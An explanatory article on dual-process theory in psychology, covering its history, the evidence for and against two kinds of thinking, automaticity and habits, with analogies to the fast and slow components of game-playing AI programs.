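# Dual-process theory (System 1 and System 2) and its use in designing game-playing AI

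## What do the terms System 1 and System 2 mean?

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories according to which people reach judgments and decisions in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. System 1 is the popular name for the fast way and System 2 for the slow one. For example, people use System 1 to recognise a friend's face and System 2 to fill in a tax return. Most people who know the terms learned them from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 bestseller by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but the idea is several decades older.

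AI researchers have borrowed the ideas of System 1 and System 2 to design game-playing programs. One part of such a program proposes a move almost at once, based on its training, while another takes longer to work out where the possible moves lead. The terms are less precise than they seem, because psychologists have changed how they define them.

The usual definitions come from Kahneman's (2002) essay *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, which grew out of his Nobel Prize lecture. The essay describes System 1 as fast, automatic, effortless, associative and hard to control or modify. System 2 is slower and effortful, takes one step at a time, and can follow rules. Kahneman also compares both systems with perception. Intuition (System 1) resembles perception in that its impressions arise without deliberate choice. But like reasoning (System 2), it deals with concepts, with the past and the future,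 and with things that words can bring to mind.

The standard illustration is a puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents first, because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents. That answer is wrong, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, and the two together cost 2x + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives 2x = 0.10, so x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

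The psychologist Shane Frederick gave the puzzle to students at two American universities, and Kahneman reports the results. At Princeton 47 of 93 got it wrong, and at Michigan 164 of 293 did. These students could all do the arithmetic. Kahneman infers that those who got it wrong never checked their answer, and that System 2 monitors System 1 only loosely. Later experiments have complicated that reading. He also warns that talk of one system monitoring another is anthropomorphic. Both terms describe the thinking of one person, not two agents in the head.

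### From a card puzzle to a bestseller

One of the first dual-process theories of reasoning came from an oddity in how people explained their choices in the selection task, invented by the British psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 3.

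Wason thought at first that people were trying to prove the rule true. His former student Jonathan Evans found a way to test this, as he recounts in *Deductive Reasoning*. He added a "not" to the rule: if there is a G on one side, there is not a 4 on the other. Most people now choose the G and the 4, which is correct because a G with a 4 on its back would break the rule. They are not reasoning any better, because in both versions they pick the cards that the rule mentions, a habit that psychologists call matching bias. Yet when Wason and Evans asked for written reasons in 1975, people with the plain rule wrote that they were trying to show it true, and people with the "not" rule wrote that they were trying to show it false.

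Wason and Evans proposed that one process had produced the choice and a different one had produced the reasons. In a further experiment, they told different groups that different solutions were correct and asked each group to justify the one it had. People found reasons for whichever solution they received, and were generally confident in them. In this early version of the theory, people used deliberation mostly to justify answers they already had. The idea that deliberation catches and corrects mistakes, which is the part of the theory that AI designers like, became prominent later.

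In 1984, Evans gave deliberation a larger role by separating heuristic processes, which pick out what seems relevant in a problem, from analytic processes, which reason about that selection. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had reached a similar distinction by studying statistical intuition. In 1971 they showed that researchers well trained in statistics still misjudged how much sample size matters when they relied on intuition, even though they knew the principle.

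By the end of the 1990s there were about a dozen such theories, each with its own vocabulary. The Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich compared them in a 1999 book and used the labels System 1 and System 2 so as not to favour any one of them. A paper he wrote with Richard West in 2000 popularised the labels, and Kahneman adopted them from that paper for his Nobel lecture, a 2003 article in the *American Economic Review* and his 2011 book.

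### What defines the two types

Stanovich, who coined the terms System 1 and System 2, has since abandoned them, as has Evans. In 2003, Evans's *In two minds* still described two cognitive systems with separate evolutionary histories, an old one shared with other animals and a recent one that is distinctively human. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) discouraged the terms because "System 1" suggests a single system in one place, when it covers many processes, including emotional reactions, inborn responses and habits practised until they become automatic. Evans and Stanovich returned to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which imply two kinds of process without specifying how many brain systems carry them out.

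Evans and Stanovich also clarified the definitions. Earlier writers had published long lists of contrasts (fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, and so on), and critics could object that the items on these lists do not always occur together. Evans and Stanovich agree, but they reply that very few of the contrasts define the two types and that the rest are correlates, features that often, but not always, accompany one type or the other.

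| | Type 1 processing | Type 2 processing |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | Needs no working memory | Needs working memory |
| **Defining** | Autonomous: runs when its trigger appears | Simulates possibilities, held apart from beliefs about the real world |
| Correlate | Fast | Slow |
| Correlate | Many operations in parallel | One step after another |
| Correlate | Unconscious | Conscious |
| Correlate | Automatic | Controlled |
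| Correlate | Biased answers | Correct answers |
| Correlate | Unrelated to general cognitive ability | Related to general cognitive ability |

Working memory is the small mental store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, such as the digits of a phone number. Defining Type 2 reasoning by its reliance on working memory is practical because experimenters can interfere with working memory. If they ask someone to remember a string of digits during a task, that person should still produce Type 1 responses but do worse at Type 2 reasoning.

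The other half of the definition of Type 2 processing is cognitive decoupling, Stanovich's term for the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one believes. A chess player who thinks "suppose I take the bishop" has to picture the board without the bishop while looking at a board that still has it. Without decoupling, the player would confuse the two boards and could not think ahead.

Speed is only a correlate of the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Someone who applies a rule quickly and carelessly is still doing Type 2 processing. This matters for the AI analogy because speed is the easiest feature for designers to copy.

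Correctness is also only a correlate of Type 2 processing. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame Type 1 processing for every error and to credit Type 2 with every right answer. How well intuition works depends on the environment. What they call a benign environment contains useful cues that the person has practised with extensively, and nobody else in it is adjusting their behaviour to exploit people who rely on intuition alone. An environment is hostile when practice has supplied no usable cues, or when somebody works out which cues trigger the automatic response and arranges them to their own advantage, as in their examples of advertisements and supermarket floor plans. A competitive game is also a hostile environment, because the opponent tries to exploit the player's automatic responses.

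With practice, rules and decisions that once took deliberate effort can also become automatic, and they then count as Type 1 processing even though they were not intuitive at first. Kahneman gives the example of chess, where a master perceives what a novice has to work out.

### When does deliberation start?

Suppose there are two types of processing. It remains to say how they share the work, and theorists have two main answers.

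Evans and Stanovich favour the default-interventionist model, and they think Kahneman does too. In this model, Type 1 processing first supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may then intervene. To override the default successfully, a person has to hold it back and find a better answer. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, someone who distrusts "10 cents" still has to do the algebra. Whether people intervene depends partly on how right the first answer feels. The more confident they are, the less time they spend rethinking it, and Evans and Stanovich note that this holds even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

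The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman proposed the parallel-competitive model in 1996. In this model, both kinds of processing start at the same time and each produces a response. If the responses differ, the person has to resolve the conflict.

The default-interventionist and parallel models explain belief bias differently. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants judged arguments with the same invalid logical form. One concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes, and 71% of participants accepted it as valid. Another concluded that some millionaires are not rich people, and only 10% accepted it. On the default-interventionist account, people first judge an argument by belief and use logic only if they stop to reason. On the parallel account, they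 use both from the start, but their judgment often follows belief.

Evans and Stanovich object to the parallel model on two grounds. Type 1 processing is usually much quicker, so the fast response would have to wait for the slow one before the two could conflict. Working memory is also too scarce to spend on every decision, most of which are routine. These are reasonable arguments about efficiency, but they don't show what people actually do. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, present evidence for a parallel model of belief bias. The distinction between the two camps is also not sharp. Evans and Stanovich count Kahneman and Frederick as default-interventionists, yet Evans had earlier quoted them as assuming that both systems can be active at once and compete to control the response.

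The designer of a program with a fast part and a slow part must choose whether to run the slow part on every move or only on some moves. Running it only on some moves uses less computation but requires a way to decide which ones.

### The vocabulary of game-playing programs

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s), and the probabilities of all available actions add up to 1. In most modern programs the policy is a neural network that computes these probabilities from the position in a single pass, without looking ahead.

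A value estimate is a prediction of how well the game will go from a given position. On a common scale, +1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss, so +0.1 means a slight advantage. This estimate too usually comes from a neural network, often the same one.

Reinforcement learning is one way to train such networks. The program plays many games and receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher reward more probable. Training can take millions of games, but the trained network responds in a fraction of a second. Kahneman likewise describes intuition as quick to operate and slow to learn.

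Tree search means looking ahead by trying out sequences of moves and comparing where they lead. Suppose the policy gives move A a prior (its probability before any search) of 0.7 and move B a prior of 0.3. The search finds two opponent replies to A, leading to positions with value estimates of +0.6 and −0.8, and two replies to B, leading to +0.1 and +0.2. A competent opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the program, so A is worth −0.8 and B is worth +0.1. The program therefore plays B even though the policy gave A more than twice the probability, which is an override in the vocabulary of dual-process theory.

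Real games are too big to search in full. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining roughly 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences. If the program follows only the three moves that its policy rates highest at each step, the number falls to 3⁴, or 81, but the program never examines a good move that the policy rates fourth. The slow part of such a program, the search, therefore depends on the fast part to choose which moves to examine and to judge the positions where it stops. Designers can also make the fast part depend on the slow part by training the policy to imitate the results of the search, a method called expert iteration.

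Newer programs often don't use a search tree. A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Surrounding software describes the state of the game to the model in text and turns the model's reply into an action. Reasoning tokens are the tokens the model writes before its reply, as it compares options or works through what might happen next. Each one takes time to produce, so their number roughly measures how long the agent has deliberated. Unlike a chess program's search, which applies the actual rules at every step, a language model can get a future position wrong when it writes about it.

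Designers of game-playing agents apply these psychological terms to AI by analogy. A trained network resembles intuition (System 1) because it turns past experience into an immediate response. Search or written reasoning resembles deliberation (System 2) because it works through possible futures before the agent acts.

In 2003 the psychologist Evans likened the learning behind most System 1 processes to that of neural networks, and described System 2 as building simulations of what might happen. The similarity to AI is only functional, though, because a chess program has nothing that corresponds closely to human working memory, on which Evans and Stanovich base their definition. "Fast component" and "slow component" are safer names for the two parts of an agent, since they describe relative speed without implying anything about psychology.

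## Does the evidence support two kinds of thinking?

People answer some questions immediately and have to work others out. Dual-process theorists go further and claim that the quick and slow answers come from two different kinds of processing. Critics think the evidence for this claim is weak. More recent experiments raise a separate doubt about whether people who get hard problems right do so by using deliberation to correct a wrong first answer.

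### Do the features occur together?

In 2009 the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that nobody had shown that the features usually attributed to the two systems occur together in two distinct sets. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, made the same objection using four features: whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient (requiring little mental effort). If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The popular version of the theory allows only two, and Melnikoff and Bargh point out that no one had checked whether the features occur together in this way.

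One of their counterexamples is the bat-and-ball puzzle, which Kaj Sotala discusses in the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. No experimenter has found a way to make people think of 8 or 13 cents first, so the answer "10 cents" is uncontrollable, which suggests Type 1 processing. But the answer comes to mind only when the reader is trying to solve the puzzle, so it is also intentional, which suggests Type 2. The standard example of an automatic response therefore mixes features from both lists.

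Evans and Stanovich can accept this example because they define the two kinds of thinking by the use of working memory, not by intention or control. With Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, they also replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that current theorists had already rejected the typology Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking. This defence is fair, but it makes the theory less informative. If someone answers without using working memory, it no longer follows that the answer was unconscious, uncontrolled or likely to be wrong, although popular accounts of System 1 rely on those inferences.

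Sotala's essay concludes that Type 2 processing, or deliberation, consists largely of Type 1 operations chained together through working memory. Most adults can't see the answer to 17 × 24, for example, but they know almost at once that 10 × 24 is 240. They keep 240 in mind, work out that 7 × 24 is 168 by similar small steps, and add the two to get 408. Each step is nearly as automatic as 2 + 2, and only storing the intermediate results and choosing the next step take effort. On this view the two types work together, and deliberation can't be more accurate than its automatic steps, so someone who misremembers 7 × 4 will get the product wrong however carefully they proceed.

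### Could a single process explain both?

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and often the same rules. Gigerenzer has often used the example of the gaze heuristic. To catch a high ball, a player can fix their eyes on it and adjust their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. Most players do this without being able to describe it, but someone can learn the rule from a book and apply it deliberately. In Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's account, the task and the person's memory limit which rules are available. The person then selects one based on how much attention they can spare and how well the rule seems to suit the situation. Deliberate judgments are not generally more accurate, because accuracy depends on whether the rule fits the environment.

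Evans and Stanovich don't use rule-following to define the two types either. By their definition, the gaze heuristic is Type 1 when a practised player uses it and Type 2 when a beginner has to hold it in working memory. The remaining disagreement is over whether thinking that uses working memory differs from other thinking in kind or only in degree.

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether people have two kinds of thinking. Researchers have often inferred two processes from a dissociation, in which a change to the task affects one sort of judgment much more than another. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) showed that this inference depends on strong assumptions. If test scores don't rise in even steps with the mental process behind them, a single process can also produce a dissociation. Their alternative, state-trace analysis, plots people's scores on one sort of judgment against their scores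 on the other in each condition of an experiment. If the points fall on a single curve that only rises, one underlying variable is enough to explain them. With this method, which makes more realistic assumptions, much of the support for dual processes in reasoning disappeared.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested the single-process view more directly. They asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two stocks, using recommendations from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. They told 67 participants to decide spontaneously and quickly, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. They compared several models of how people might combine the recommendations. Some models work through explicit steps, such as following the most accurate expert who prefers one stock to the other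 and ignoring the rest. Another is a network in which recommendations and options simultaneously strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles on one stock.

Those who reflected took longer and made better choices, but they did not rely more on step-by-step rules, which they should have done if deliberation were a different kind of process. The network model fitted most people best in both groups. This is good evidence that one mechanism can produce both quick and slow decisions. However, participants could see all the information throughout, so they had little to store in working memory, and the result may not extend to problems that rely on it more, such as 17 × 24.

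### Does deliberation correct intuition?

The default-interventionist model predicts that people who correctly solve a problem with a tempting wrong answer think of the wrong answer first and then correct it. For a long time, the main evidence for this was that correct answers take longer. But someone who answers slowly and correctly may never have considered the wrong answer.

The two-response experiment, which Valerie Thompson and her colleagues introduced in 2011, gets around this by asking for two answers to each problem, one immediate and one considered. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used stricter conditions. In one of its problems, a person picked from a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers is described as strong, and participants judge whether that person is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. Many people say a boxer. But engineers outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so strength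 would have to be 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers for the two to be equally likely. The other problems were syllogisms in which logic and belief lead to different answers.

In the strictest of their four experiments, each trial went like this:

1. The participant sees four dots in a three-by-three grid for two seconds and memorises the pattern.
2. The problem appears a line at a time. Once the question is on the screen, the participant has three seconds to answer.
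3. The participant rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
4. The same problem appears again. The participant takes as long as they like, answers, and rates their confidence again.
5. The participant picks out the memorised pattern from four options.

Memorising the dots occupies the working memory that deliberation needs. Bago and De Neys chose the three-second limit by timing other people who only read the problems and clicked on an answer at random. This took an average of 2.9 seconds for the group problems and 2.6 for the syllogisms, so participants in the real experiment had little time to do more than read. Of the other three experiments, one used only the time limit, one used only the dots, and one only told participants to answer quickly. In the dots-only experiment, participants reported the pattern before the problem reappeared, so they had nothing else to remember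 while giving their second answer.

The four experiments included 419 people. The table shows how often each pair of answers occurred on problems with a tempting wrong answer, averaged over the experiments.

| First answer, then final answer | Group problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
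| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most correct final answers had been correct at the first response (74.8% on the group problems and 87.6% on the syllogisms). People who started out wrong corrected themselves only about 15% of the time on the group problems and 11% on the syllogisms. The chance to reconsider raised accuracy from 33% to 40% on the group problems and from 46% to 48% on the syllogisms.

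With only two options, some first answers will be right by luck. Bago and De Neys doubt that guessing explains the pattern, because people did far better on control problems, where the tempting answer was also correct. On the control versions of the group problems, people were right both times in about 90% of trials, whereas guessers would have done equally well on both kinds. Some participants may also have managed to deliberate within three seconds. But if quick correct answers depended on deliberation, making deliberation harder should have reduced them, and it did not. On the syllogisms, people were right both times in 35% of trials when they had only been told to be quick, and in 50% when they also faced the time limit and the dots. One weakness is that the strictest experiment left out about 17% of trials because participants had missed the deadline or forgotten the dots.

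Later studies found the same pattern with the bat-and-ball puzzle. Many people who say "5 cents" think of it straight away, so getting the puzzle right does not show that someone checked their first answer. Kahneman may still be right to infer that people who say "10 cents" fail to check theirs.

Deliberation still helps somewhat. A large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that restricting deliberation on a wide range of classic reasoning problems reduced accuracy from 62% to 52%. Deliberation also helps people explain their answers. Bago and De Neys (2019) found that people who quickly gave a correct answer often struggled to justify it, while those who gave it after reflection could usually justify it. Beauvais (2024) found better justifications after deliberation in two of three tasks. Wason and Evans also saw deliberation as justification in their early work, but here the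 answer being justified is correct.

### How do people know when to deliberate?

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that these results expose two connected problems in the traditional theory.

Theorists had assumed that people can reach some answers only by deliberating, an assumption De Neys calls exclusivity. These answers included the logical answer to a reasoning problem and the decision to sacrifice one person to save five in a moral dilemma. But in two-response experiments, people have given both kinds of answer immediately. De Neys concludes that there is no solid evidence for exclusivity in the tasks on which the theory was built. He adds that no experiment could disprove it completely, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds or how much memory deliberation requires, so a defender can always say that the time limit was too generous.

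The other problem is explaining how people switch from intuition to deliberation. If they begin with intuition and deliberate only when they need to, they must have some way to detect that need. The traditional answer is that System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when the two conflict. But a person can notice that "10 cents" conflicts with the result of the algebra only after doing the algebra, which already requires deliberation.

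De Neys considers several solutions and finds that none of them works. If people monitored their intuitions with a small amount of deliberation, either that would be enough to find the right answer, and they wouldn't need the more demanding kind, or it wouldn't be, and they would have nothing to compare the intuition with. Adding a third system to detect conflicts doesn't help, because it too would have to wait for the deliberate answer. Sloman's parallel model needs no switch, but De Neys rejects it as inefficient, as Evans and Stanovich did. The claim that people start deliberating only when someone prompts them is consistent, but it can't explain those who correct themselves unprompted.

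De Neys's own solution is to give up exclusivity. He proposes that intuition can suggest both the tempting answer and the correct one, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Writing the strengths as I₁ and I₂, he defines uncertainty as

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

People start deliberating when their uncertainty, U, rises above a threshold and stop when it falls below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 for someone and "5 cents" has a strength of 0.2, U is 0.3, so they answer "10 cents" without deliberating. For someone else, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, so U is 0.9 and they start to deliberate. If checking the sum reduces the strength of "10 cents" to 0.2, U drops to 0.5 and they stop, with "5 cents" now the stronger answer. When a problem brings no answer to mind, both strengths are zero and U is 1, so the person has to deliberate.

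This avoids the circularity, because the conflict that triggers deliberation is between two intuitions. (Designers of AI agents have a similar problem when they build a gate, the rule that decides when to call the slow component.) The formula is only a first attempt. De Neys notes that two weak intuitions of strength 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would give 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But the new formula also gives zero when nothing comes to mind, so people would never deliberate about a completely unfamiliar problem.

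The journal published 34 commentaries with the article. In *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) argue that research on mindreading (how people work out what others think) provides abundant evidence for exclusivity. De Neys replies that even very young children have quick ways of doing this successfully. He accepts that exclusivity may hold in some areas, including unfamiliar ones where people have not had a chance to build the right intuition. But he says that wherever it does hold, people have no reliable internal signal that they should deliberate.

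Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects to the kind of experiment on which both sides rely. When a stereotype competes with a statistic, the result shows which had more influence, but little about how well people can handle the statistic when nothing interferes. Sherman and Klein (2023) question whether De Neys's revised theory is simple or testable enough to be worth keeping. Simon Handley and two colleagues suggest that people may reach quick correct answers for the wrong reasons, by responding to a superficial feature of a syllogism, such as repeated wording, that happens to go with valid arguments. De Neys thinks this is unlikely to be true of so many different tasks, but he agrees that only experiments can decide it. The philosopher Keith Frankish goes further than De Neys by proposing that System 1 generates deliberation as well as triggering it, a view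 close to Sotala's. De Neys is not sure how anyone would test that.

De Neys also agrees with Melnikoff and Bargh that there is no evidence that intuition and deliberation differ in kind rather than degree. He keeps the two-part vocabulary because he finds it useful, and because a single-process theory must also explain what makes people think harder. Evans and Stanovich have dropped exclusivity in their recent work. The theory's leading defenders therefore now hold a considerably weaker version than the popular one.

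### When thinking longer does not help

If uncertainty arises from competing intuitions, people who make a mistake should sometimes feel unsure even when they have had no chance to reflect. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested this with trivia questions, half of which contained an error. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although it was Noah who took them. In three experiments, some people noticed the errors even under time pressure and a memory load. Those who missed them were less confident than they were on ordinary questions. Both effects tended to depend on how close the wrong word was in meaning to the right one, as Moses is closer to Noah than Goliath is.

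The people who most need this doubt may feel it least. In a study of problems like the one about engineers and boxers, Beucler (2025) found that people who relied heavily on stereotypes were less sensitive to their own errors. They did not take the group sizes into account when choosing an answer or when judging how confident they were in it.

*Thinking in Vain*, a 2026 paper by Beucler and colleagues, offers an explanation. They gave 151 people problems of this type and used large language models to measure how strongly each description suggested one group or the other. For most participants, a model with a single running total of evidence accounted for their choices, confidence and response times, and the stereotype had far too much weight in that total. In models of this kind, a person gathers evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and deliberating longer means setting the threshold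 higher. A higher threshold is of little use to someone who weighs the evidence badly, because they keep weighing it the same way. The researchers then checked data from 2,428 people in other reasoning studies and found that thinking longer did not lead highly biased participants to correct substantially more of their errors.

*When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)* (Beucler and De Neys, August 2026) uses these findings to argue against treating deliberation as a general remedy for bias. Telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly. Paying them to be right, even with very large sums, doesn't help much either, and on some problems it makes their answers worse. Beucler and De Neys recommend working on people's intuitions as well as encouraging them to deliberate. De Neys assumes that practice produces good intuitions, but he wrote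 in 2023 that there was still little direct evidence for this, although some early training studies were promising.

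## Why are well-practised responses hard to override?

With enough practice, a task becomes quick and nearly effortless, which psychologists call automaticity. This causes trouble when the task changes. A driver used to having the steering wheel on the left may reach for the gear stick with the wrong hand in a car with the wheel on the right, even though they know where the stick is.

### Practice changes what people notice

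In the best-known experiments on automaticity, people search for letters and digits. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) describes a task in which people memorise up to four target characters, then watch 20 displays flash past, each with up to four characters, and say whether a target appeared. The other characters are distractors.

In the consistent-mapping version, a character that is a target on one trial is never a distractor on another. For example, people might always look for digits among consonants. In the varied-mapping version, the same consonants are used as both targets and distractors, so J may be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

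With varied mapping, people did much worse when they had more targets to remember or more characters to check. With consistent mapping, these numbers made almost no difference, and every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people searched in two ways. In controlled search, they compare the characters on the screen with the memorised ones, one pair at a time, so four targets and four characters can take 16 comparisons. In automatic detection, a practised target draws attention by itself, however many other characters surround it.

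If that is right, people should find it hard to stop noticing a practised target. Shiffrin and Schneider tested this with four new participants, using nine consonants from the first half of the alphabet and nine from the second. One set served as targets and the other as distractors. At first, participants spotted just over half of the targets. After about 900 trials, they spotted about 90%. They said they had kept repeating the memorised letters to themselves for roughly the first 600 trials, and gradually stopped needing to.

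After 2,100 trials the experimenters swapped the two sets and told the participants about the swap. Performance fell well below the same people's starting level as beginners. They needed about 2,100 more trials to get back to 90%, more than twice as many as the first time.

Participants did worse than beginners after the swap, so it must have done more than make their practice useless. Shiffrin and Schneider argued that the old targets, now distractors, still drew attention and so disrupted the deliberate search for the new targets. Participants may also have learned to ignore the old distractors, which they now had to find. The study had only four participants, but the effect was large.

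Chow (1986), in *Automatic detection, consistent mapping, and training*, doubted that easy searches show automaticity of this kind. Digits and letters differ in shape as well as category, so people might pick out the targets by shape without having learned them. Chow tested this on two groups of 12 students. One group searched with digits and angular letters such as K and X, and the other with angular letters and round ones such as B and C. Each session had only 300 trials, and the targets of one consistent session became the distractors of another, so by Shiffrin and Schneider's standards nobody should have developed automatic detection.

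Yet the supposedly automatic pattern appeared. With consistent mapping, accuracy (corrected for guessing) fell by only one or two percentage points for each extra character on the screen, but with varied mapping it fell by nearly five. Chow also complained that Shiffrin and Schneider had never specified how much training automaticity requires, which let them explain almost any result.

This is a good objection to inferring automaticity from the effect of display size, but it does not explain the reversal experiment. The two halves of the alphabet differ in shape by the same amount whichever half contains the targets, so people who relied on shape alone should have adapted to the swap fairly easily. Participants instead took a long time to recover, which suggests that they had learned which particular letters to look for.

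### Practice as a store of remembered answers

Shiffrin and Schneider thought of automaticity in terms of attention, but Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explained it in terms of memory. A child who is learning to add works out 5 + 3 by counting, which is slow but reliable. After seeing the same sum many times, the child remembers that the answer is 8. Adults can still add by counting, but they rarely need to.

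Logan assumes that paying attention to something is enough to store a memory of it and to retrieve memories of earlier encounters with it. He also assumes that each encounter leaves a separate memory, which he calls an instance. When a familiar problem comes up, all its instances race against one another and against the slower rule (counting, in the child's case), and the first to finish can supply the answer.

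An example with invented numbers shows how quickly memory overtakes the rule as instances accumulate. Suppose the rule always takes 1 second, and the time to retrieve any one instance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 seconds. The chance that a single instance takes more than 1 second to retrieve is e^(−1/2), or 61%, so memory finishes first 39% of the time. With n instances, the rule finishes first only if every retrieval takes more than 1 second, which has a probability of e^(−n/2).

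| Stored instances | Memory wins | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 39% | 0.79 s |
| 3 | 78% | 0.52 s |
| 10 | 99% | 0.20 s |

The person answers sooner because the fastest of ten attempts usually beats the fastest of three, even though neither the rule nor any single memory has become faster. In Logan's simulations with more realistic distributions, the rule took between 350 and 450 milliseconds on average and retrieval took 400 or 500. Averaged over all the combinations, the rule still finished first 21% of the time after 16 encounters with a problem and 16% after 32.

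The race also accounts for the usual shape of a learning curve. In nearly every skill that psychologists have measured, the time T that a task takes after N practice trials follows a power law,

T = a + bN^(−c)

where a is the fastest time a person could ever reach, b is the amount they can improve, and c is how quickly they do so. Early practice helps most. In the example above, retrieval alone takes 2/n seconds on average, so a second instance saves a full second, while an eleventh saves about 0.02 seconds. Logan proved that a race between memories produces such a curve for a broad class of retrieval-time distributions. He also derived a new prediction, that the spread of a person's response times should shrink with the same exponent c as their average.

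According to this theory, automaticity is specific to the problems a person has practised, so a child who has memorised 5 + 3 is no quicker at a sum they have never seen. Logan suspects that Shiffrin and Schneider's participants needed thousands of trials partly because arrays of letters are hard to remember. When there are only a few memorable problems, people can begin to respond from memory within a single session.

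The theory also suggests why old answers persist. Attending to a problem is enough to retrieve what went with it before, so people can't choose not to be reminded. If someone has 1,000 instances of an old answer and 100 of a new one, all equally quick to retrieve, an old one will come to mind first 91% of the time. In practice, the new answer probably has a better chance than this. Logan assumes that people retrieve memories formed in pursuit of the same goal, and a new instruction may count as a new goal. People can also reject a remembered answer that doesn't suit the task and use the rule instead, if they have time.

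### Habits and goals

Psychologists who study action usually speak of habits, which they contrast with goal-directed actions, those people choose for their expected results. In *Habits in Dual Process Models*, Wood, Labrecque and colleagues define a habit as a disposition to respond in a particular way in a particular context. People form habits by repeating an action in the same setting until the setting alone brings the action to mind. Rewards matter while the habit is forming and much less afterwards.

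In one study, people who habitually ate popcorn at the movies ate about as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn. Someone eating only for enjoyment would have left most of it.

Wood and colleagues place habits on the fast, automatic side of dual-process theory, but they regard habit as narrower than automaticity. A cue that activates the goal of going shopping may lead a person to cycle, walk or drive, whereas a habit produces the same response each time. They also stress that people can usually control their habits by holding back the response or avoiding its trigger. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) add that researchers will learn more by testing when habits guide behaviour, when goals do, and how the two interact.

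There is some evidence that habits and goal-directed actions rely on different parts of the brain. In a three-month study that Wood and colleagues describe, monkeys practised sequences of button presses. The researchers then temporarily inactivated parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to control action. Inactivating one part made the monkeys worse at new sequences but left habitual ones intact, while inactivating another mainly disrupted the habitual ones.

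In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) argue that habits and goals can work together. A regular tea drinker may decide to make tea because they want some, and then go through the familiar steps without deciding on each one. The paper contrasts this with the traditional view, in which the link between stimulus and response strengthens with training until it outweighs the person's knowledge of what the action achieves.

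### Cached and planned values

Computer scientists have a precise way of describing an action that outlives its usefulness. A learner can store a single number for each action, its cached value, which summarises how well the action has paid so far. Learning of this kind is called model-free, because the learner needs no model of what the action leads to. After each trial it updates the value Q by the rule

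Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward it has just received and α, the learning rate, determines how far each new reward shifts the old estimate.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1, and an action has given a reward of 1 for so long that its cached value is 1. Another action has a value of 0.5. If the first action stops giving rewards, its cached value falls by a tenth each time the learner tries it, to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. After six trials it is 0.53, still above the alternative. After the seventh it is 0.48, and the learner switches.

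A model-based learner, or planner, stores what each action leads to and how much that result is worth. If it learns that the result is now worthless, it recalculates the action's value as 0 and switches at once. However, it has to repeat this calculation for every choice. In a game-playing program, the fast component's trained network holds cached knowledge and tree search does the planning, although a search that uses the network's priors can inherit its mistakes.

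The cached learner behaves rather like the popcorn eaters, and many researchers have treated model-free learning as a model of habit. But it doesn't explain why a habit should keep getting stronger with practice. If the learner's value starts at 0, it reaches 0.65 after ten rewarded trials, and three unrewarded trials would then bring it below 0.5. After 50 rewarded trials the value is 0.995, and it would take seven unrewarded trials. After 10,000 it would still take seven, because the value has converged on 1.

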